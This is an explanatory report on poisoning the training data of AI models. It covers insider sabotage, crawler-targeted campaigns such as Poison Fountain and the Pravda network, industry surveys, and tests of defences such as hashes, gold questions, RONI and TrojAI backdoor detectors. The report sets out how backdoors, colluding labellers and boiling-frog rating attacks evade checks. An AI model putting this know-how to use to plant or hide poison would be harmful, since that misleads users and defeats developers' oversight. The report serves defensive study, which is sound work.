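According to unconfirmed accounts on Chinese social media, the intern secretly added destructive code to shared model files. If so, he attacked the training process rather than the data, aiming to make training fail, so this would not be data poisoning. He was also not a data supplier, because he worked for the developer.

The case is still relevant to the supplier route because it is a rare confirmed example of someone with legitimate access deliberately damaging a model's training. Some people might otherwise consider this too far-fetched to plan for. ByteDance issued its statement two months after the dismissal, in response to rumours that had already spread online. Without those rumours, outsiders might never have heard of the case.

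### Campaigns aimed at crawlers

Some people who plant material on the web say openly that they want to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links that they can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to its faulty code. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members worked for major American AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). On its website, the project describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species.

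At the launch, Landymore could not say how many websites would take part or whether developers would easily filter the material out. The 14 documents that *Anti-AI in the Wild* later found in Common Crawl show that a crawler reached the material, but they are far too few to show that any model became worse at programming.

A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has had more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. In June its members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary stating that Trump was dead. The summary has since been corrected. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

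AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story, which suggests that the model was trained on it. A much simpler explanation is that the search engine found the posts and the model summarised them, with no change to its weights. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists DuckDuckGo's assistant among those that can search the web for answers.

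The same confusion affects another widely shared example. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That speed suggests the chatbots found the page through search, rather than through training as the title implies. Collecting, filtering and training on new web pages normally takes months, as the dates of Olmo 3's sources show.

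Answers drawn from web searches can still mislead many people, and they give an attacker much quicker feedback than training does. They also matter to ordinary businesses. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the Reddit group's methods were functionally similar to those brands use to try to appear in chatbots' answers. The kettle maker could copy the journalist's method in an afternoon, but the effect would last only while the page stayed online and ranked well.

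### What the Pravda network has changed

The Pravda network is the most prominent campaign that may have affected both search and training. Its websites publish in many languages but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspected that the sites were meant for crawlers and began to call the practice "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of ten leading chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their 450 answers. In 56 answers they linked directly to the network's articles.

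Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable news sources had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that the results did not support the idea that grooming had succeeded.

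The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picked claims that the network was known to promote, and a third of its questions openly asked for disinformation. Its 33% figure is a fair measure of how chatbots handle such requests, but weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see the network's claims.

Neither study shows that the network changed a model's weights. A link to an article suggests that the chatbot found it through search. Without a link, the chatbot may have learned the claim in training, read it on another website or agreed with a misleading question. Training is an unlikely explanation for NewsGuard's results, because Common Crawl held very few of the network's English-language pages in late 2024, and models on the market in early 2025 had mostly learned from older text.

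That argument is weaker for newer models, because Common Crawl held far more of the network's pages a year later and some of those pages have passed curation. Researchers could test for an effect by asking the same questions with web search turned off, and by comparing models trained before and after the pages appeared. But the claims also circulate on Russian state media and social networks, so a model that repeated one might have learned it there.

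### How many practitioners have met poisoning

News reports cover only the cases that become public, but surveys can also reach people whose employers have never disclosed an attack. In the best-known early survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed machine learning developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on a list would affect their organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, ahead of model theft with six.

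The question was about potential harm, not past experience, so this result does not show that poisoning is common, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain the answer, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. The sample was also small and unusual, since 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as security, health care and finance.

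According to the interviews, security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine learning or respond to them. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their systems. A low number of reported attacks from these organisations would therefore have been very weak evidence that attacks were rare.

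Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about experience directly. They surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly in Europe and the United States, and asked whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. The descriptions they gave show how misleading that figure would be on its own:

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
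|---|---:|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Inputs designed to fool a finished model | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Two of the 139 people (1.4%) described poisoning. If the nine unclear replies had all described it too, the figure would be 7.9%. Even a random sample of this size could easily produce two such replies if the true rate were anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. This sample wasn't random, because the team recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities. Nine people they approached declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or had never come across the subject, which may have raised the figure. Another declined because of confidentiality, which may have lowered it.

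One of the two poisoning replies was vague and mentioned only systems that someone had retrained to give false outputs. The other comes closest in these surveys to a case of poisoning by a supplier's staff. An anonymous practitioner wrote that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, "feel threatened by automation, and either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", and that this harmed the models.

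Nobody has confirmed this account, and it omits how many workers were involved, what they did to the labels and how the practitioner knew their motive. Stalling would delay a project without poisoning it. A manager might also mistake careless work for sabotage, since both produce wrong labels. But the motive is plausible and differs from the one in most experiments. These workers would have wanted the model to fail, which is the aim of availability poisoning, and would have had no use for a hidden trigger.

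A third participant described an accident that could easily be mistaken for an attack. A badly configured filter caused so many samples of one malware family to enter a training set that the new model performed worse than the old one. From the outside, this would have looked much like the flood of files at VirusTotal.

More recent surveys have not settled the question. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports on a study of professionals at several companies, but the sample was too small to support conclusions about the whole industry.

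### How much training data outsiders can reach

In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the training data. A larger survey by much of the same team, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), tested how often this is true. Of the 271 respondents, who all worked directly with AI models or their data, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public.

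Training data that is closed to outsiders may still come from public sources. Among the people whose training data was closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could poison those datasets by changing the public sources before the company collected from them, without access to the company's own files.

The team then compared its results with the amount of data that researchers had altered in published attacks, most of them on image classifiers.

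| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Practitioners who took this share from public sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | At most 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | At most 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

The first two figures in the last column are upper estimates, because the survey's answer options did not match the categories and about a fifth of the participants did not answer. Most papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the data, which was the least common range in practice. Companies tended to take either a lot of their data from public sources or none. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the attacker's capabilities.

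The gap between the papers and practice is probably wider than the table suggests, because no one person controls all the data a company takes from public websites. If a company takes 20% of its data from such websites, someone who could edit a few of them might reach a thousandth of that 20%.

However, the criticism applies mainly to older experiments. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed far less than 10% of the data. The criticism still applies to the preference-data experiments in which the attacker controlled 5% of the examples, unless the attacker was a large supplier.

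The survey also asked who could send inputs to the finished model, since many backdoors need the attacker to supply the trigger. Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs. That figure probably understates the risk from backdoors with everyday triggers such as "kettle", which customers supply themselves.

Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models that came from someone else. Those models could carry a backdoor from the original developer's data even if the company fine-tuning them kept its own data secure. Asking companies about access to their own training data would not reveal this.

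The results apply better to ordinary business users of machine learning than to the companies that build large language models. Over half of the participants worked with data that had between 10 and 1,000 features per example, such as a table of customer records, and few used datasets as large as a web crawl. The team also excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. The 71.6% figure therefore can't be applied to chatbot developers, whose models learn mostly from public text.

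### Why so few cases are on record

Participants in the same survey also rated how likely they would be to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Grosse and colleagues judged the answers too uninformative to analyse. One possible reason is that participants had no basis for an estimate and chose a number near the middle.

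A poisoning attack enters the public record only if someone notices that the model is misbehaving, works out that poisoned data is the cause, concludes that the poisoning was deliberate, and tells the public. Backdoors are designed to go unnoticed, and the flood of malware samples shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from an accident. A company that identifies an attack also has good reasons to keep quiet. For example, a former contractor or customer of a breached supplier may sue within days, as happened to Mercor, according to The Next Web's dates.

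Suppose that people notice one poisoning attack in five, correctly identify half of those, and publish one in ten of the cases they identify. These numbers are invented, but they show how the losses multiply. Each attack would have a chance of *p* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01 of becoming public. If there had been *N* independent attacks, the chance of an empty record would be

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of finding no cases after 100 attacks would be about 37%. It would take about 300 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%. If half of all attacks became public, the chance would be 3% after just five attacks. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that people would notice and report, such as making a popular chatbot talk nonsense. It is very weak evidence against attacks that give a model a small, lasting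 preference for one company's products.

The organisations that collect incidents can't do much to correct this. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. They compared nine databases and collections, the largest of which had more than 16,600 entries by July 2026. Most relied on news articles and other public sources instead of reports from the organisations involved, so a count of entries would largely measure what journalists had written about. Many entries also concerned ethical problems with no attacker.

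Only one of the nine collections, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), used anonymous reports. It combined published cases with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Grosse and colleagues found that published reports usually left out crucial information about the company and the application, which made it impossible to investigate the attackers' motives properly. The security company Vectra AI checked analyst reports and surveys for its guide to data poisoning, and none gave a figure for how often it happens.

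New rules may improve the record, although developers cannot report poisoning they have not noticed. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European standards body ETSI has adopted the reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for a standard. Under that scheme, an incident must involve actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of people's rights, so a backdoor that a developer found before anyone used it would count only as a vulnerability.

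Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for attacks themselves. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks that used expired image domains, and Microsoft's researchers looked for links that tamper with assistants' memories. Both searches were possible because the evidence was on the open web. Outsiders can't search a labelling company's records or a chatbot's user ratings, so for those routes the public depends almost entirely on what the companies notice and choose to disclose.

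## Tests of defences at each point of entry

A developer can check a supplier's delivery, a batch of user ratings or a set of web pages before training on it. Researchers have tested some of these checks against attacks and estimated the effect of others from real data, but several are still only proposals.

### Signed deliveries from suppliers

Suppliers usually protect a delivery with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The supplier calculates the hash and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recalculates the hash from the file that arrives and compares it with the signed one.

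Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, built a web service called VAMP that authenticates datasets, training software and finished models. A dataset's creator also produces a signed manifest, which records where the data came from and contains hashes of the examples and their labels. A public ledger can hold a copy of the manifest so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. A strong hash reveals practically any change to a file, whereas statistical poison detectors miss some poison and raise false alarms.

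Weak hashes are less reliable. Stokes and colleagues noted that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack that damages image classifiers through changes too slight to notice, warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. It recommends keeping a clean master copy and checking that strong hashes of the training data match those of the copy.

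Even a strong hash proves only that the data have not changed since someone signed them. Suppose a labelling company compares two kettles and honestly judges Birch to be the better one. The table shows two ways to falsify that verdict. Its hashes are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Who falsifies the verdict | Verdict when signed | Signed hash | Verdict received | Buyer's hash | Result |
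|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider, during delivery | Birch | 4f1a | Ash | 90c3 | Buyer rejects it |
| An employee, before signing | Ash | 90c3 | Ash | 90c3 | Buyer accepts it |

The buyer receives the same false verdict both times, but the hash exposes only the outsider.

Access logs help more against employees, because they record who changed each example and when. They can't prevent the first attack, but a buyer who discovers it can trace the examples to one person and remove everything else that person changed. But if the attacker used stolen credentials, like those exposed in the Mercor breach, the buyer would trace the examples to the wrong person.

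### Independent labellers and hidden test questions

To catch a dishonest labeller, a buyer can have several people label each example and take the majority answer. If each of three labellers independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An error rate of 10% per person becomes 2.8% for the group, at three times the cost.

Majority voting fails when labellers' mistakes are not independent. If two of three labellers have agreed to choose Ash kettles, they win every vote, however careful the third is. *AVeCQ* (2023), a paper on an anonymous crowdsourcing system, acknowledges that whoever posts a task could skew the final answer by colluding with just two workers. The poster could also help those workers obtain quality scores they had not earned. A dishonest manager at a labelling company could collude with workers in a similar way.

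A buyer can make collusion harder by assigning examples to labellers at random. If three people label each example and a share ν of a large workforce colludes, the colluders have a majority on 3ν² − 2ν³ of the examples. Rando and Tramèr's attacker had to corrupt 5% of the conversations. That would take 5% of the workforce with one labeller per conversation, but about 13.5% with three. The buyer loses this protection if a dishonest supplier decides who labels what.

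Disagreement among honest raters also helps the attacker. Suppose that each honest rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. A majority of three such raters would pick the worse answer about 22% of the time. If an attacker who always picks the worse answer replaces one of them, this rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²), because the attacker loses only when both honest raters pick the better answer.

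Hidden test questions, often called gold questions, require less extra work. The buyer mixes tasks with known answers into the real ones and drops workers who get too many wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 2,500 examples would get 50. But if the buyer keeps reusing a small set of questions, workers learn to recognise them.

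*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research showing that rewards tied to test questions make workers more accurate, and other research showing that colluding workers can defeat the questions. Test questions that improve accuracy may still miss sabotage. A worker who lied on a random 5% of tasks would get only two or three of the 50 test questions wrong, which might look like ordinary carelessness. One who lied only about kettles would pass unless a test question was about kettles.

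The same paper proposes testing raters with preference questions that have highly certain answers, since a buyer can't fairly mark someone wrong on a close call. But the RankPoison attack reverses close calls, so its false ratings would mostly fall on pairs that could not serve as test questions.

### Limits on each user's influence

The operator of a self-learning system usually knows less about its users than a buyer knows about its suppliers, so it may limit how much each account can contribute. If an update uses *N* ratings and counts at most *c* from each account, an attacker with *a* accounts controls at most *ac*/*N* of the data. Without a cap, one account could submit all 200 poisoned ratings used in *LLM Hypnosis*, whereas with a cap of five the attacker would need 40 accounts.

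This is a calculation rather than a test result, and the cap limits the attacker's share of the data, not the damage. Attackers can get around it with fake accounts. The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter could use thousands of accounts, and with a cap of five reports per account, every thousand accounts could still submit 5,000 false reports. A shop could make fake accounts expensive to use by counting only ratings from people who had bought something, but it would then learn nothing from those who left without buying because the assistant was unhelpful.

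Limits can also remove honest feedback from minorities. Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 10,000 users are blind, and only they downvote answers that identify a kettle's buttons by colour. A filter that removed feedback from small groups who disagreed with everyone else about one topic would discard their votes, just as it would discard those of 20 fake accounts run by a kettle maker. The strictest firewall rule in *WAPP* similarly blocked most legitimate usernames.

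Operators can also delay updates and keep old versions of the model. Holding ratings for a week gives the operator time to notice a burst of new accounts and slows attackers who learn by trial and error. But a spam filter that waited a week would also take a week to learn about a new kind of spam. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, though only after users had noticed the problem.

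Comparing each version of a model only with the previous one would miss a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker shifts the model slightly with each update. If an assistant recommended one kettle one percentage point more often after each update, an alarm set to go off at a two-point change would never go off, even after 20 updates. Comparing each version with a fixed, trusted one would set off the alarm at the second update. The operator would then have to work out whether the shift came from poisoning or from a real change in customers' tastes.

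### Rejecting email that makes a spam filter worse

The best-tested defence against poisoning by users is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues developed for the spam filter SpamBayes. RONI measures how much each new message harms the filter before the filter learns from it. In their 2008 test, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 emails for training and 50 for testing. They trained one filter on the 20 emails and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compared the two filters on the 50 test emails. They repeated this five times for each message and rejected the message if it made the results significantly worse on average.

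RONI caught every email that contained a whole dictionary and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam, so a simple threshold could separate the two kinds of email.

The team later ran a larger test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1%. The table shows how often the filter correctly recognised legitimate mail. For the targeted attacks, it covers only the messages the attacker wanted to block.

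| Content of the attack emails | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Common words from online discussion groups | 47% | 95% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Half the words in the target message | 5.8% | 19% |
| All the words in the target message | 0% | 21% |

RONI again rejected every dictionary email. But it removed only 7% of the targeted attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all.

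When there was no attack, RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. A filter trained on the rest recognised slightly less legitimate mail (95% instead of 97%) but caught more spam (87% instead of 80%), perhaps because some of the rejected messages were misleading training examples. Training with RONI took about a hundred times as long. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow the filter in learning to catch it.

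Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's cut-off scores after an attack, because the attack emails raised the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. With the new cut-offs, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

Retraining a large language model to test every rating would be far too expensive, but an operator could test whole batches of ratings. Like any ordinary accuracy test, a batch test would still miss most backdoors. An operator could add questions about kettles to the test, but would first need a reason to suspect that topic.

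### Hashes and snapshots for web data

Defences at the collection stage vary widely in how much evidence supports them:

| Defence | Attacker it is meant to stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of listed images | Someone who replaces an image later | In use; cost measured on real data |
| Copying articles in random order | Someone who times an edit to a snapshot | Calculated from past edits |
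| Holding a snapshot for a day | Someone whose edit volunteers would soon undo | Estimated from past edits |
| Requiring agreement among websites | Someone who controls few websites | Proposed |
| Handling comments separately | Someone who posts on other people's pages | No known test |
| Comparing successive crawls | Someone whose text stays up only briefly | No known test |

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning if the curator calculates them before an attacker takes over a domain and the downloader discards every image that no longer matches its hash. They don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the curator hashed them, just as signatures don't protect against data poisoned by a dishonest signer.

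A strict hash check would discard many harmless images, because web images often change for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 copy of the image dataset CC-3M with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62% of the images still available, though website owners may only have cropped, resized or re-encoded them. Another kind of hash tolerates such small changes, but attackers can design poisoned images that match the original image's hash.

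Hashes also work only if people check them. Two of the older datasets in the study already came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. The hash-checking option that the team added to img2dataset could reach more people, since that tool made 75% of the requests to the team's domains.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being online when the software copied the article. That is higher than the team's 6.5% estimate for the current system, but that estimate was deliberately cautious. A fairer comparison is the 32% of reversals that take more than an hour, too late to stop a well-timed edit. By this rough measure, random order would cut the attacker's chances by two-thirds.

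The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Accepting corrections only from trusted moderators prevents attackers from using the delay to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers undo from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. A day's delay would hardly matter to developers such as Olmo 3's, who used a Wikipedia snapshot more than two years old.

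Both proposals work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators. Attackers could also use fake accounts to restore an edit each time a volunteer removed it. Neither proposal would stop a subtle change that looked correct to the moderators.

### Comments and changing web pages

For ordinary web pages, which have no trusted curator, Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might trust an image and caption only if the pair appeared on many websites. This would stop someone who owned a few domains, but it would also discard most original work, which may appear in only one place. It would do little against the Pravda network or paid press releases, because those campaigns work by spreading the same text across many websites.

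Developers could drop comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Current filters work on whole pages, which is partly why HalfLife estimated that about 4% of comments planted on pages with comment sections would reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that website owners decide who can post, crawler operators decide what to save, and developers decide what to filter. Developers could therefore make this change on their own. But it would remove useful material, because replies are the main content on many forums. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included questions and answers generated from Reddit.

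Comparing successive crawls would apply the idea behind the one-day hold to the whole web. A developer would use a passage only if it appeared in two crawls some months apart, which would exclude spam that moderators deleted between them. But spam that nobody deleted would still pass, and the developer would lose every page the crawler had visited only once.

A change between crawls is also a poor sign of an attack, because web pages change constantly and by any amount. As the CC-3M images show, rejecting changed content would mostly remove harmless material.

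### Looking for backdoors in finished models

If poison gets past these checks, someone can still look for a backdoor in the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme to develop methods for this. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models made by others and can't see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

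Beginning in 2020, research teams submitted detection software, and evaluators ran it on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare with. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

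The evaluators scored each detector by how likely it was to rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors all scored 1, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

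Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the scores by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may not need a backdoor that works every time. Syros and colleagues' poisoned coding agents issued the harmful command in 33–95% of tests. Those backdoors would have been too unreliable for the original 2024 test set.

Clean models caused false alarms too. A model trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may use grass to identify cows, and a detector can flag this flaw as a planted trigger. Teams also tuned their detectors to each round, so the detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

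The programme later turned to removing backdoors. It scored each attempt by multiplying the proportional fall in the attack success rate by the share of normal accuracy that remained:

((*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀) × (*C*₁ / *C*₀).

Here *A* is the attack success rate, *C* is accuracy on clean inputs, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after treatment. A treatment that cut attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 76% would score 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. One promising method, selective amnesia, trains the model on random labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset.

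Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean. Their programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so it left out the most widely used systems of 2026. A general preference for one brand of kettle would be even harder to find with these methods, because it has no trigger.

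### What the security agencies recommend

In joint guidance from May 2025, agencies including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advise organisations to record every change to their data, signed by the person who made it, in a database where users can add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data.

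For web data, the agencies adopted most of Carlini and colleagues' proposals, including hashes, randomised or delayed snapshots, and agreement among websites. They also want dataset curators and model developers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised. This certification guarantees little, because a developer who has never looked for poisoned data could give it honestly.

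Later that year, experiments by Souly and colleagues undermined one of the agencies' recommendations, which was to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. The experiments showed that extra clean text does little to weaken a backdoor, though it may still help against availability poisoning.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the first version of a second document, which gives guidance on AI supply chains. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined a revised version in March 2026. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision added advice to quarantine and test data before adopting it. The guidance recommends that organisations store outside data on isolated computers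 and scan the data automatically for problems, including poison, before moving it to internal systems.

The eight agencies acknowledge that hashes and signatures do not detect changes made before publication. They recommend requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists a model's training data sources and known limitations, and keeping a register of approved model versions. They also advise testing models regularly, particularly those that keep learning, and protecting the reference data used for comparison, because poisoning it would make the tests worthless.

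Quarantine works well for ordinary malware, which scanners can often recognise. It is less useful for poisoned data that scanners cannot detect, and the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed most of the poisoned agent records. Both documents also suggest comparing several models trained on different data. This can give mathematical guarantees for classifiers, but the eight agencies note that it may cost too much for lower-risk uses.

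### Whether anyone can screen the web

The main objection to these recommendations is that nobody can check everything. Reese and colleagues say it is impractical for a single organisation to fully vet outside datasets and models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners concede that they can't yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data, and call filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

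The objection is right about human review of web data. Reading the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix at one minute each would take about 26,000 people a full year. The objection is much weaker for suppliers' data. At two minutes each, one person could read the 42,500 conversations in Rando and Tramèr's experiment in about nine months, but would not find the hidden preferences that subliminal learning can pass on.

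Automatic screening of the web can also be practical even if most of the pages it flags are clean. Suppose a filter caught 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones. Among 3.15 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 3.15 million clean pages, or roughly 12,700 for every poisoned page it caught. No team could investigate them all, but the developer could discard them and lose only about 0.1% of the data. An attacker who needed 250 pages to get through would then have to plant about 25,000.

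Such a filter is hard to build. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues found that examples from published poisoning attacks passed ordinary curation filters at rates close to those for clean text. They concluded that developers need to check where content comes from or whether it is correct, not just how well written it is. Running code against tests could expose some of Poison Fountain's errors, but there is no equivalent test for an opinion about a product such as a kettle.
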